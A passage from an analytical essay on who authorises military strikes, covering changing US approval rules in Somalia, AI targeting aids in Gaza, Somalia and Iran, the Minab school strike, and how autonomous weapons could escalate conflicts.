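| Obama, from May 2013 | The head of the agency proposing the strike, if other senior officials all agreed and the president had been told; otherwise the president |
| Trump, from 2017 | Whoever held the authority delegated in an approved plan |
| Biden, from October 2022 | The president |
| Trump, from January 2025 | The 2017 rules again |

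Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), Obama also approved an operational plan for each campaign. Each plan had to state the objectives, the conditions for a strike and how long the authority lasted. Normally a strike required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Plans could also let an agency use its own process to approve attacks on targets such as vehicle bombs, without sending each one to the White House.

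The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) moved the decision from named individuals to plans for whole campaigns. An agency could propose "a persistent campaign of direct action", stating what kinds of target it would attack and what level of official would approve each strike. The president had to approve some plans, such as those against a new group, and officials below him could decide on the rest. The policy kept the requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed.

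Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, President Biden then took back the power to approve each person an agency wanted to kill, and each approval lasted only until the next annual review. To attack anyone else, an agency needed an exception from the president, either in advance or case by case. Even these rules did not cover self-defence, so a commander whose troops or Somali partners were under fire did not need approval from Washington.

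Trump restored the 2017 rules on 30 January 2025. Weeks later his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that gave commanders in Africa more freedom. Officers had wanted this because they thought the previous White House was too involved, and too slow when a target was about to disappear, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). Officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington (*Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*). Weiss (2026), an analyst of African insurgencies, says local commanders now authorise the strikes.

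The number of US strikes in Somalia has changed as the rules have changed. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Biden's four years. There were 124 in 2025 alone. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that this is more than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined. US Africa Command had acknowledged another 106 in 2026 by 3 December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

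The looser rules probably caused part of this rise, and a spokeswoman for Africa Command linked the two directly. But an administration that wanted more strikes would loosen the rules and also ask for more strikes. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) quotes David Sterman, an analyst at the think tank New America, who saw "a demand signal from the White House for escalation". If he is right, the administration intended the escalation and got it by delegating.

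Delegation did change who was killed, since Biden's strikes mostly targeted senior figures and attacks on lower-level fighters have now become routine. One defence official told CBS that the new approach could damage armed groups faster but carried a greater risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this has happened, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) cites a *Guardian* investigation that found American strikes on Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children.

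Trump left targeting decisions in Somalia to his commanders but kept others for himself. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) records that he personally directed the 2025 strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites and ordered the attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

### Has authority moved up?

Over these six decades, the technology for controlling individual attacks from a distance improved almost continuously, but the authority to approve them did not move up the chain of command with it. Johnson chose bridges to bomb at lunch meetings when he had teleprinters and telephones, while Trump has live video and leaves most targets in Somalia to officers in the region. Drones and satellite links changed fairly little between 2013 and 2025, yet the power to approve a named target moved down the chain of command, back up and down again, mostly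 because voters had changed the president.

This counts against the strong form of the centralization view, in which technology drives the change. Simonetti and Tripodi partly concede this when they say that the Marines' freedom in 2003 was a matter of choice. A weaker form still holds, in which networks make central control available and leaders use it for targets that could cause them serious political trouble, such as a capital city or an Iranian nuclear site. NATO's sample matrix similarly requires SACEUR's approval to strike an enemy president but leaves missile launchers to lower commanders. Leaders also tend to use central control after a disaster, as Washington did after Amiriyah.

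It is less clear whether close control limits escalation. In Vietnam it may have helped keep China out of the war, but the United States still sent ground troops. There were few strikes in Somalia under tight rules, but the presidents who imposed those rules wanted few strikes. We cannot know how Kosovo would have gone with Short in charge. At most, we can safely say that close control lets leaders rule out particular attacks they already know to be dangerous. It gives them little protection against a danger nobody has noticed, such as an embassy that has moved.

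Political oversight has not consistently produced bad targeting. The delays over North Vietnam were harmful, and the last attack on the Ba'ath headquarters looks pointless. But the planners chose the Amiriyah bunker before Washington took over approvals, and the CIA proposed the wrong building in Belgrade. Politicians usually approved or inherited these mistakes rather than introducing them.

### Twelve seconds a target

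If a machine produced targets faster, a political leader would have much less time to consider each one. An hour spent on a package of nine targets, like Rolling Thunder 53, allows an average of nearly seven minutes for each, enough for a few questions. An hour spent on 300 targets allows 12 seconds. The leader would still approve every strike, which on paper would be closer control than any government has ever had over its forces, but would have too little time to make a real decision about almost any of them.

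Military staffs in the Gaza war and the 2026 campaign against Iran have already used AI to help produce targets faster than any cabinet could review them individually. A leader can instead approve classes of target, which is a return to target sets and the 2017 rules, or review only the cases that a person or program flags as sensitive.

Software could strengthen political control by flagging sensitive targets. A program can compare every proposed target with every known embassy, hospital and foreign-owned refinery, and it checks the 280th as carefully as the first. But it would not have caught the mistake in Belgrade, where the supposed warehouse was the Chinese embassy, because the databases had the embassy at a different location.

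Summaries have the same weakness. Software that writes a twelve-second summary also determines what the leader never sees, much as a program that drafts a target list can leave out fuel depots. Clinton had only a few lines to read, and people wrote those. A telephone call to a diplomat might have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but more approvals based on such short summaries would not have.

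### Orders that nobody questions

One intelligence officer doubted the target in Belgrade and told colleagues before the attack, but no one who heard his doubts stopped it. His failure is a reason to make such warnings easier to raise. A system that carried orders straight from a leader to a weapon would instead remove the people who raise these warnings.

Subordinates have sometimes prevented a dangerous escalation by refusing an order. In June 1999, after the bombing had ended, Russian troops reached the airfield at Pristina before NATO's did. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, wanted to block the runway. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British officer who would have had to do it, refused and reportedly told him, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." The British government backed Jackson, and NATO and Russia settled the matter by negotiation, whereas a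 machine that obeyed Clark would have blocked the runway.

Disobedience is not always wise, because officers also disobey in order to fight harder. In 1971 and 1972 General John Lavelle's crews bombed North Vietnamese sites outside the published rules, and some of them filed false reports to cover it up. A machine that kept to those rules would have blocked the missions. Yet a subordinate, an Air Force sergeant, exposed the violations by writing to a senator. Recordings released decades later showed that President Nixon had privately favoured looser rules, so a machine that followed the published ones might not have done what the president wanted.

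To keep political control, leaders mostly need their subordinates to ask questions. An officer who asks "are you sure?" leaves the decision with the leader and gives him a reason to think again. Governments can discourage such questions without any new technology. In February 2025, after the Trump administration dismissed the top lawyers of the US Army, Navy and Air Force, Hegseth said he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief". Under the rules of 2011 and 2012, such a roadblock was enough to halt a strike.

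Simonetti and Tripodi want senior, experienced officers to stand between the leader and the machine, which seems right. A government could require a named officer to review any order that a machine would otherwise carry out at once, and give that officer time to object. But the leaders who most need the officers' advice would be the most likely to find it slow, and they could do away with it much more easily if the machine worked without it.

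## What has happened where AI helps to produce target lists

Armed forces already use software to help draw up target lists, so there is some experience to test the theory against. Nearly all the documented cases involve decision-support systems, which propose targets for people to approve and attack. The evidence is therefore much more relevant to Roff's claim about list-making than to weapons that attack by themselves.

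These systems do different amounts of the work. *Stop Saying "AI"* distinguishes programs that process intelligence from programs that nominate targets. A program that draws a box round every truck in a drone's video reduces the time an analyst spends searching the footage, while one that ranks the trucks by importance does part of what a NATO commander does when approving a prioritized target list.

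### Habsora and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two such systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

Habsora was attractive because it produced targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that a machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

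Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the anonymous accounts of six intelligence officers, which the magazine +972 published in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mainly checking that it belonged to a man. They also said that commanders had allowed attacks likely to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant.

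The military rejects this account. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people to attack. According to the official position set out in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, the military uses AI only in the early stages of gathering intelligence, after which people corroborate the information and legal advisers review the attack. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

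Both systems almost certainly exist and helped to find targets. How long officers spent on each name is still disputed, and nobody outside the military can say how much of the civilian harm the software contributed to. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, without separating civilians from fighters, and no public record shows which strikes began with a suggestion from the software.

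Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use reports on the Israeli case to argue that such software does more than assist. They conclude that it increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They attribute this risk to a combination of speed, system error and users' biases.

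Their case study relies on reported use, so it cannot settle the argument about the 20 seconds. But their main point holds even if the military's account is entirely accurate. If AI is used only at the start, the analysts and lawyers who come later still review candidates it helped to find, and they cannot easily notice what it left out.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to sort through drone footage by computer. Google worked on it at first but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir stepped in. The early version picked out people and vehicles in video but did not compile target lists. Analysts and commanders decided what to do about what it found.

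Detection software can add a target even when a person decides whether to attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the American raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in Syria in 2019. Most of the surveillance was on his compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Without the software, the commander might never have considered attacking the vehicle. The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

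Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before then with those in the two years after. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from them by division.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
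|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

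The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot show that Maven was responsible for either part. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and civilians would be safe. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved Maven. Shabibi accepts that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role from this evidence is "nigh impossible", and claims only that none of it supports the promise of less harm.

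The timing suggests that the rules, more than Maven, explain the increase in strikes. Africa Command counted about 15 strikes in 2016 and 35 in 2017, and most of the 2017 strikes took place before Maven arrived. The software was also poor. By one account, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's developers had trained it on footage from there. But software that unreliable is more likely to have caused individual mistakes than driven a whole campaign.

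The military's account of the harm was very different from Airwars'. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties from hundreds of attacks over more than a decade. The command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

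### The campaign against Iran

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had come much closer to making target lists itself. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign, the Maven Smart System could combine radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, identify the unit best placed to attack each target, and suggest weapons and approaches. Commanders could also ask it for lists of targets by category, such as missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, it could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It did part of this with Anthropic's language model Claude, although the Pentagon has since barred the company in a dispute over permitted uses.

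Ranking targets by strategic importance is close to the work that Roff called inherently strategic. A commander could reorder the list, but would have to find reasons to depart from it. An ally or diplomat who wanted a target left alone would have to reach the commander before the commander clicked to approve it.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. They included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target or only showed an officer where the nearest aircraft was, so it is unclear how many of the targets came from the software. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day.

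Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how a commander could go from identifying a target to attacking it in a single system by clicking on a screen. These statements can both be true, because a click is a human decision, though it may be made very quickly.

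### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most counts put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 120 children. According to Just Security, the school shares a block with buildings that were lawful targets because the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used them. The school building was once part of the Guards' base.

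凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying American reports of the Pentagon's inquiry, says that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database of targets. Seven years later, the main database still described the site as military.

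Accounts of AI's part in the strike have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* drew the same conclusion from its own sources. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive. In May, Klare wrote that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

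In September, Bloomberg published officials' accounts of the unreleased inquiry. The officials named flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline on a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, therefore overstates the role they gave AI. Some people at Central Command had apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

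These accounts fit together fairly well. People let a record go out of date, and the software passed it on. On this reading, AI did not choose the school, but some of the staff who might have checked the record did not, because they thought the software already had.

The mistake at Minab closely resembles the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which happened without AI. In both cases the military relied on databases that were years out of date. In 1999 nobody asked the diplomats who knew where the embassy was, but in 2026 an American computer system already contained an analyst's correction. A program with access to both that system and the outdated database could have compared them in seconds. Minab is therefore a reason to connect software better as well as to slow down approval.

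The Minab school strike is also hard to explain by haste alone, because planners usually have more time to check targets for the opening day of a war than for any later day. The inquiry should show whether they used that time. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded its findings within a week, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, officials said they would withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The administration had still not admitted responsibility.

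At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) expressed this worry in the headline *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*.

### 167 hours a day

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and that each needs ten minutes of one person's attention. Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours of work every day. A headquarters could meet that demand by hiring more reviewers or by shortening the reviews.

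| Review per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | What a reviewer has time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 | Reading the file, checking the dates of the images, asking one question |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 | Reading a summary and looking at one image |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | Confirming one or two facts on the screen |

The times are invented, except for the shortest, which matches the disputed reports about Lavender. As reviews get shorter, reviewers first drop the checks that require looking outside the file, such as ordering a new satellite image, searching another database or telephoning someone who knows the town. A reviewer with 20 seconds can still notice that a file is missing a legal signature. In Minab the key fact was in a different system, so even an attentive reviewer who read only the file could have approved the strike.

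Reviews also need not be hasty. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 57 hours of work, or eight people on eight-hour shifts. If an intelligence officer, a lawyer and an operations officer each spent ten minutes on every target, the work would take 22 people, which a military able to carry out 13,000 attacks could provide. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven matched, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Commanders could have assigned some of the staff no longer needed to check targets.

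Hiring more staff does less to help the person with engagement authority, because many people can together work 167 hours in a day but one general or minister cannot. Leaders who want that many attacks have to approve rules instead of individual targets. The rules can specify the classes of target, the score a suspect must reach and the number of civilians an attack may put at risk. Governments already do something similar when they approve target sets and levels of collateral damage.

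With software, however, a rule can also determine how long the list is. Suppose a program has scored 50,000 men on how likely they are to be fighters, and it lists 4,000 of them if commanders set the threshold at 90 but 15,000 if they set it at 80. An air force short of targets could get 11,000 more by lowering the threshold, without learning anything new about anyone. One of +972's officers described something like this, saying that the total kept changing because it depended on where commanders set the threshold. Another recalled constant pressure to produce more targets. A minister who asks for 200 attacks a day could therefore determine the threshold without ever seeing it.

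Dorsey (2025) warns in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that reliance on calculated limits on civilian deaths could displace the case-by-case judgement needed to weigh harm against military advantage, and make civilian harm seem normal. The worry seems justified. A limit of 20 deaths is supposed to mark the point at which a more senior officer must decide, but under time pressure officers can easily come to treat 19 deaths as acceptable.

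It is less clear that people approve whatever a machine suggests. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to over-rely on the algorithm than 702 comparable members of the public. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close copy of a military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli personnel. Reluctance to trust the system was widespread, especially when an attack threatened many civilians, but it faded when the system gave explanations.

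This is good evidence that soldiers can resist a machine's advice, but weaker evidence that they would on a busy night, with hundreds of files waiting and a superior asking for more. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the Israeli experiments, wondered whether the personnel would have behaved the same way if nobody had been studying them. Resistance can also do harm. When the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its answer, according to Kahn and colleagues.

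### Did the software or the policy drive the strikes?

High rates of attack have two obvious explanations. Software may have pushed the rate up by producing targets faster than anyone could consider them. Or leaders may have wanted many attacks, relaxed the rules, and used software to carry out their wishes.

Policy decisions made by people, not programs, explain a good deal of what has happened. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each attack in Gaza, when the limit in earlier fighting had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. In the United States, Amnesty International USA points out that the Trump administration made deep cuts to the Pentagon's programmes for limiting civilian harm the year before Minab.

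American strikes in Somalia suggest that the Maven software did not drive the rate of attack. The military had a much better version of Maven under President Biden than in 2017, yet it carried out fewer strikes there in his four years than in 2025 alone, after Trump loosened the rules.

High strike rates also predate AI targeting software. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the pace of precision strikes in Iran as unprecedented in modern American history. But by the US Air Force's count, coalition aircraft struck nearly 20,000 aim points in about a month of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One target can have several aim points, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the Iraq campaign shows that a government willing to pay for enough staff could bomb at a very high rate without AI.

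Ekelhof found that armed forces can run out of prepared targets, so the software explanation is stronger where staff and time are scarce. In *A choking(?) engine of war*, Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022) call targeting one of the "engines" of war, because a war could effectively halt without a continuous supply of targets. They also stress that people carry out the process. Using examples from Iraq in 2003, they distinguish staff who kept it going as planned from staff who modified or challenged it.

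If they are right, a shortage of targets has restrained war, though nobody designed it to. When the list ran out, somebody had to make a political judgement about whether to look for more targets, move on to a more sensitive class of target or stop. A system that turns damage reports into a new list within minutes removes that occasion for judgement. The government can still stop the war, but an empty list no longer prompts it to consider doing so.

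Faster list-making also increases the total risk to civilians that an existing rule permits. Suppose a government allows each attack to risk up to 20 civilian lives. If its staff can prepare two targets a day, the rule permits attacks that risk up to 40 civilian lives a day. If software raises the number of targets to 100 a day, the same rule permits attacks that risk up to 2,000. The permitted daily risk has then grown fiftyfold without any change to the rule, and quite possibly without officials meeting to discuss it.

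On the present evidence, policy explains better than software why leaders attacked so much and accepted so much harm, though software better explains how fairly small staffs kept up the pace. These cases suggest that machines have taken on some of the work of selecting and ranking targets, though none shows a machine taking over the aims of a war. They also suggest that governments have not always adjusted their rules to match the machines' larger role.

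### Records that would help to settle it

Militaries probably have much of the evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations, or could start collecting it. These records would be the most useful:

| Record | If software drove the strikes | If policy drove them |
|---|---|---|
| Dated orders on casualty limits and required scores | Strikes rise while the rules stay the same | Strikes rise soon after leaders relax the rules |
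| Origin of each target | Most of the additional targets begin as software proposals | Targets from human analysts increase as well |
| Review times and rejections | Both fall when the software arrives | Both fall after a demand for more strikes |
| Strikes in places without the software | Little change | A similar rise |

The item in the last row would have improved the Somalia study most. Airwars had no comparison country where Washington loosened its rules but did not introduce Maven. Even without one, the Pentagon could divide the 153 later strikes by whether they used the software and compare the harm.

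Few of these records are public. The number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), Africa Command no longer shares its assessments of civilian harm, so nobody can use official figures to repeat even the crude before-and-after comparison.

In April 2018 an American drone strike near El Buur, in Somalia, killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The military first announced that it had killed five terrorists. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes the internal review, released under the Freedom of Information Act. Analysts had felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible and had disagreed about who was in the vehicle. The strike took place four months after Maven reached the country. If such a file also recorded whether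 a person or a program had first picked out the vehicle, it would be better evidence about AI than the total number of strikes before and after Maven arrived.

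## Whether autonomous targeting could escalate a war beyond political control

The case that autonomous weapons would cause unintended escalation rests on their speed, their reactions to one another, the facts their sensors cannot detect, and the ways an enemy might misread them. The campaigns in Somalia, Gaza and Iran are poor evidence about wars that grow against their leaders' wishes, because governments wanted most of the extra strikes. Roff's argument about target lists doesn't show that escalation would follow either, since a machine that made strategy could in principle make a war smaller.

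### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it knows that it is raising the scale or scope of a conflict, as NATO's members did in 1999 when they agreed to bomb Yugoslavia's electricity supply. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) divides unintended escalation into two kinds. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts as it intended but does not realise that it has crossed the other side's red line. It is accidental when the state did not intend the action, which happened because equipment malfunctioned, somebody made a mistake or a commander lacked full control of his forces.

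The hypothetical strike on the radar with foreign technicians was inadvertent escalation, because the pilot hit the target she aimed at. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an accident, though it caused a diplomatic crisis rather than a wider war.

An autonomous weapon could cause either accidental or inadvertent escalation. If a drone fires because of a software fault, that is an accident. The drones that attacked a neutral aid convoy in an earlier example had no fault, and their government had authorised the patrol, so that case is closer to inadvertent escalation. Better engineering would reduce malfunctions, but it would not prevent a weapon that works perfectly from attacking something its government would have spared.

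### Faster than leaders can confer

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that waits for an attack to land may not survive it, so its software has to dodge or shoot back within a split second of the first signs of an attack. The software could mistake sun glint for a rocket flame and start shooting before anyone in either capital knew.

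They contrast this with the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Once the cause was sunlight reflected off clouds, and once it was a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people checked again and found the error. They had time because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

The best-known case is from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite reported one American missile launch and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that he relied on a gut feeling, the oddness of such a small attack and his distrust of the system. Sauer (2020), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that no fully automated system could have made that decision. This is probably too strong, since a programmer could write a rule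 to doubt any attack by only a few missiles. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, whereas Petrov could doubt the warning without one.

Militaries are leaving less time for such doubts. At the Dubai Airshow in 2019, the head of the US Air Force presented a simulated attack on an enemy warship. A satellite detected the ship, and machines passed the data along until an American destroyer was assigned to fire a missile. Firing was the only step that still needed a human decision. If a military automated that decision too, Sauer warns, an error at the start of the chain would reach the end almost at once.

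Horowitz and colleagues extend the worry to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours might use nuclear weapons early, or let field commanders decide when to use them. But they also say that software that interprets satellite and radar data more quickly could reassure leaders that no surprise attack is under way, which would give them more time to think. They add that faster reactions might give one side more time but harm both sides if both have them.

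A slow weapon can also escape political control. Horowitz and colleagues discuss Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a reported top speed of 70 knots. It would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Moscow could not recall it, Russian diplomats might be negotiating an end to the war while the torpedo was still on its way. Leaders cannot confer for thirty minutes when drones react in seconds, but the extra time a slower weapon allows helps them only if they can stop it.

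### When automatic systems react to each other

Two automatic systems can each follow a sensible rule and together produce a result that neither owner wanted. Altmann and Sauer give an example from Amazon in 2011, where the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million. Two booksellers were using software to set their prices. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's program charged 0.998 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other's charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

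0.998 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27

which is enough to raise it more than tenfold in ten rounds. It stopped when one of the sellers noticed.

The same arithmetic applies to forces that return fire automatically. Suppose that for each drone it loses, one side shoots down *a* enemy drones, and the other side shoots down *b*. Losses grow from round to round if *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. Neither military can work out the product in advance, because each knows only its own rule. A cautious military that shoots down one drone for every two it loses (*a* = 0.5) would still be drawn into a growing battle if its enemy shot down three for every one it lost.

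Financial markets have had similar problems. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped drive American share prices down within minutes. Automatic circuit breakers then suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that stock markets have an authority above the traders that can impose circuit breakers on all of them. Countries have no such authority above them, and rivals are unlikely to train their swarms together to find out how they would interact.

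Altmann and Sauer accept that this mechanism would operate only if both sides had fast autonomous weapons. That excludes most of the wars in which countries have used armed drones so far.

### Two drone patrols over a strait

An invented example shows how quickly an exchange of fire could grow and which limits would stop it. Two countries, North and South, each keep 40 armed drones over a disputed strait. Neither government wants a war. Each has programmed its drones to shoot down two enemy drones for every one it loses, and each reply takes ten seconds. If North loses its whole patrol, its coastal missile battery will automatically attack the airfield that launched South's drones. Each cabinet needs thirty minutes to confer.

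| Minutes and seconds | Event | North's drones left | South's drones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A northern drone mistakes sun glint for a missile launch and shoots down a southern one | 40 | 39 |
| 0:10 | South's drones shoot down 2 | 38 | 39 |
| 0:20 | North's drones shoot down 4 | 38 | 35 |
| 0:30 | South's drones shoot down 8 | 30 | 35 |
| 0:40 | North's drones shoot down 16 | 30 | 19 |
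| 0:50 | South's drones shoot down the remaining 30 | 0 | 19 |
| 1:00 | North's coastal battery fires at the airfield | 0 | 19 |
| 4:00 | The missiles kill 30 people at the airfield | 0 | 19 |
| 30:00 | Both cabinets are ready to decide | 0 | 19 |

By the time the leaders can act, North's cabinet knows that it has lost 40 drones but probably doesn't know that one of them fired first by mistake. South's cabinet has 30 deaths to explain to the public. If South now bombs the coastal battery, it will be escalating deliberately in response to an attack that neither government knows was an accident.

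Three kinds of limit would have changed the outcome, if both countries had adopted them:

| Limit | What happens | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on replies: each patrol may fire two shots, then needs an officer's permission | Shooting stops after 20 seconds | 4 drones |
| Geographic boundary: no automatic attacks on land | The drones still fight, but nobody attacks the airfield | 61 drones |
| Default to cease: permission to fire lapses 15 seconds after a patrol's first shot | Shooting stops after 10 seconds | 3 drones |

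The boundary prevents the deaths, and the other two limits also prevent most of the drone losses. A different boundary that kept the patrols out of each other's range would have prevented the first shot from hitting anything. The default to cease works only if it takes effect before the losses occur, so a permission that lapsed after a minute would have been too late, because North had no drones left by then.

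North could also have stopped this exchange alone by capping its own patrol, even with no cap on South's. North would have lost four drones and South two, because South's drones fire only in response to losses and would have stopped once North's did. But a cap is dangerous against an enemy that knows about it and wants to attack. South could destroy the whole patrol and expect only two shots in return. A government might accept that risk for drones, which it can replace, but not if they were guarding a ship with 300 people aboard.

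### What a weapon cannot know about its target

In the strait, a limit on the number of shots was enough because the drones were much alike. But some targets could widen a war with a single hit. The danger is greatest around nuclear weapons, because conventional and nuclear forces often share radars, bases and command systems. Sauer calls this "entanglement", a term nuclear specialists already use.

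In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. The station was part of the network that warns Moscow of incoming nuclear missiles, and American officials worried about how Russia would react. People chose that target, presumably for a reason, but an autonomous weapon programmed to attack large Russian radars could hit such a station without anyone having considered the nuclear risk.

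A government can put a fixed site like Armavir on a no-strike list, but mobile launchers are harder to exclude. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a drone's camera cannot show which one it is carrying. An officer looking at the same image wouldn't know either, but she could ask before firing.

Altmann and Sauer also fear that swarms could make nuclear forces seem vulnerable even if nobody attacked them. A government that expected to lose its nuclear weapons might use them first. Small drones carry little explosive, but they could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes. Sauer adds that the American Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship built to follow submarines, might one day threaten the missile submarines a country relies on for retaliation.

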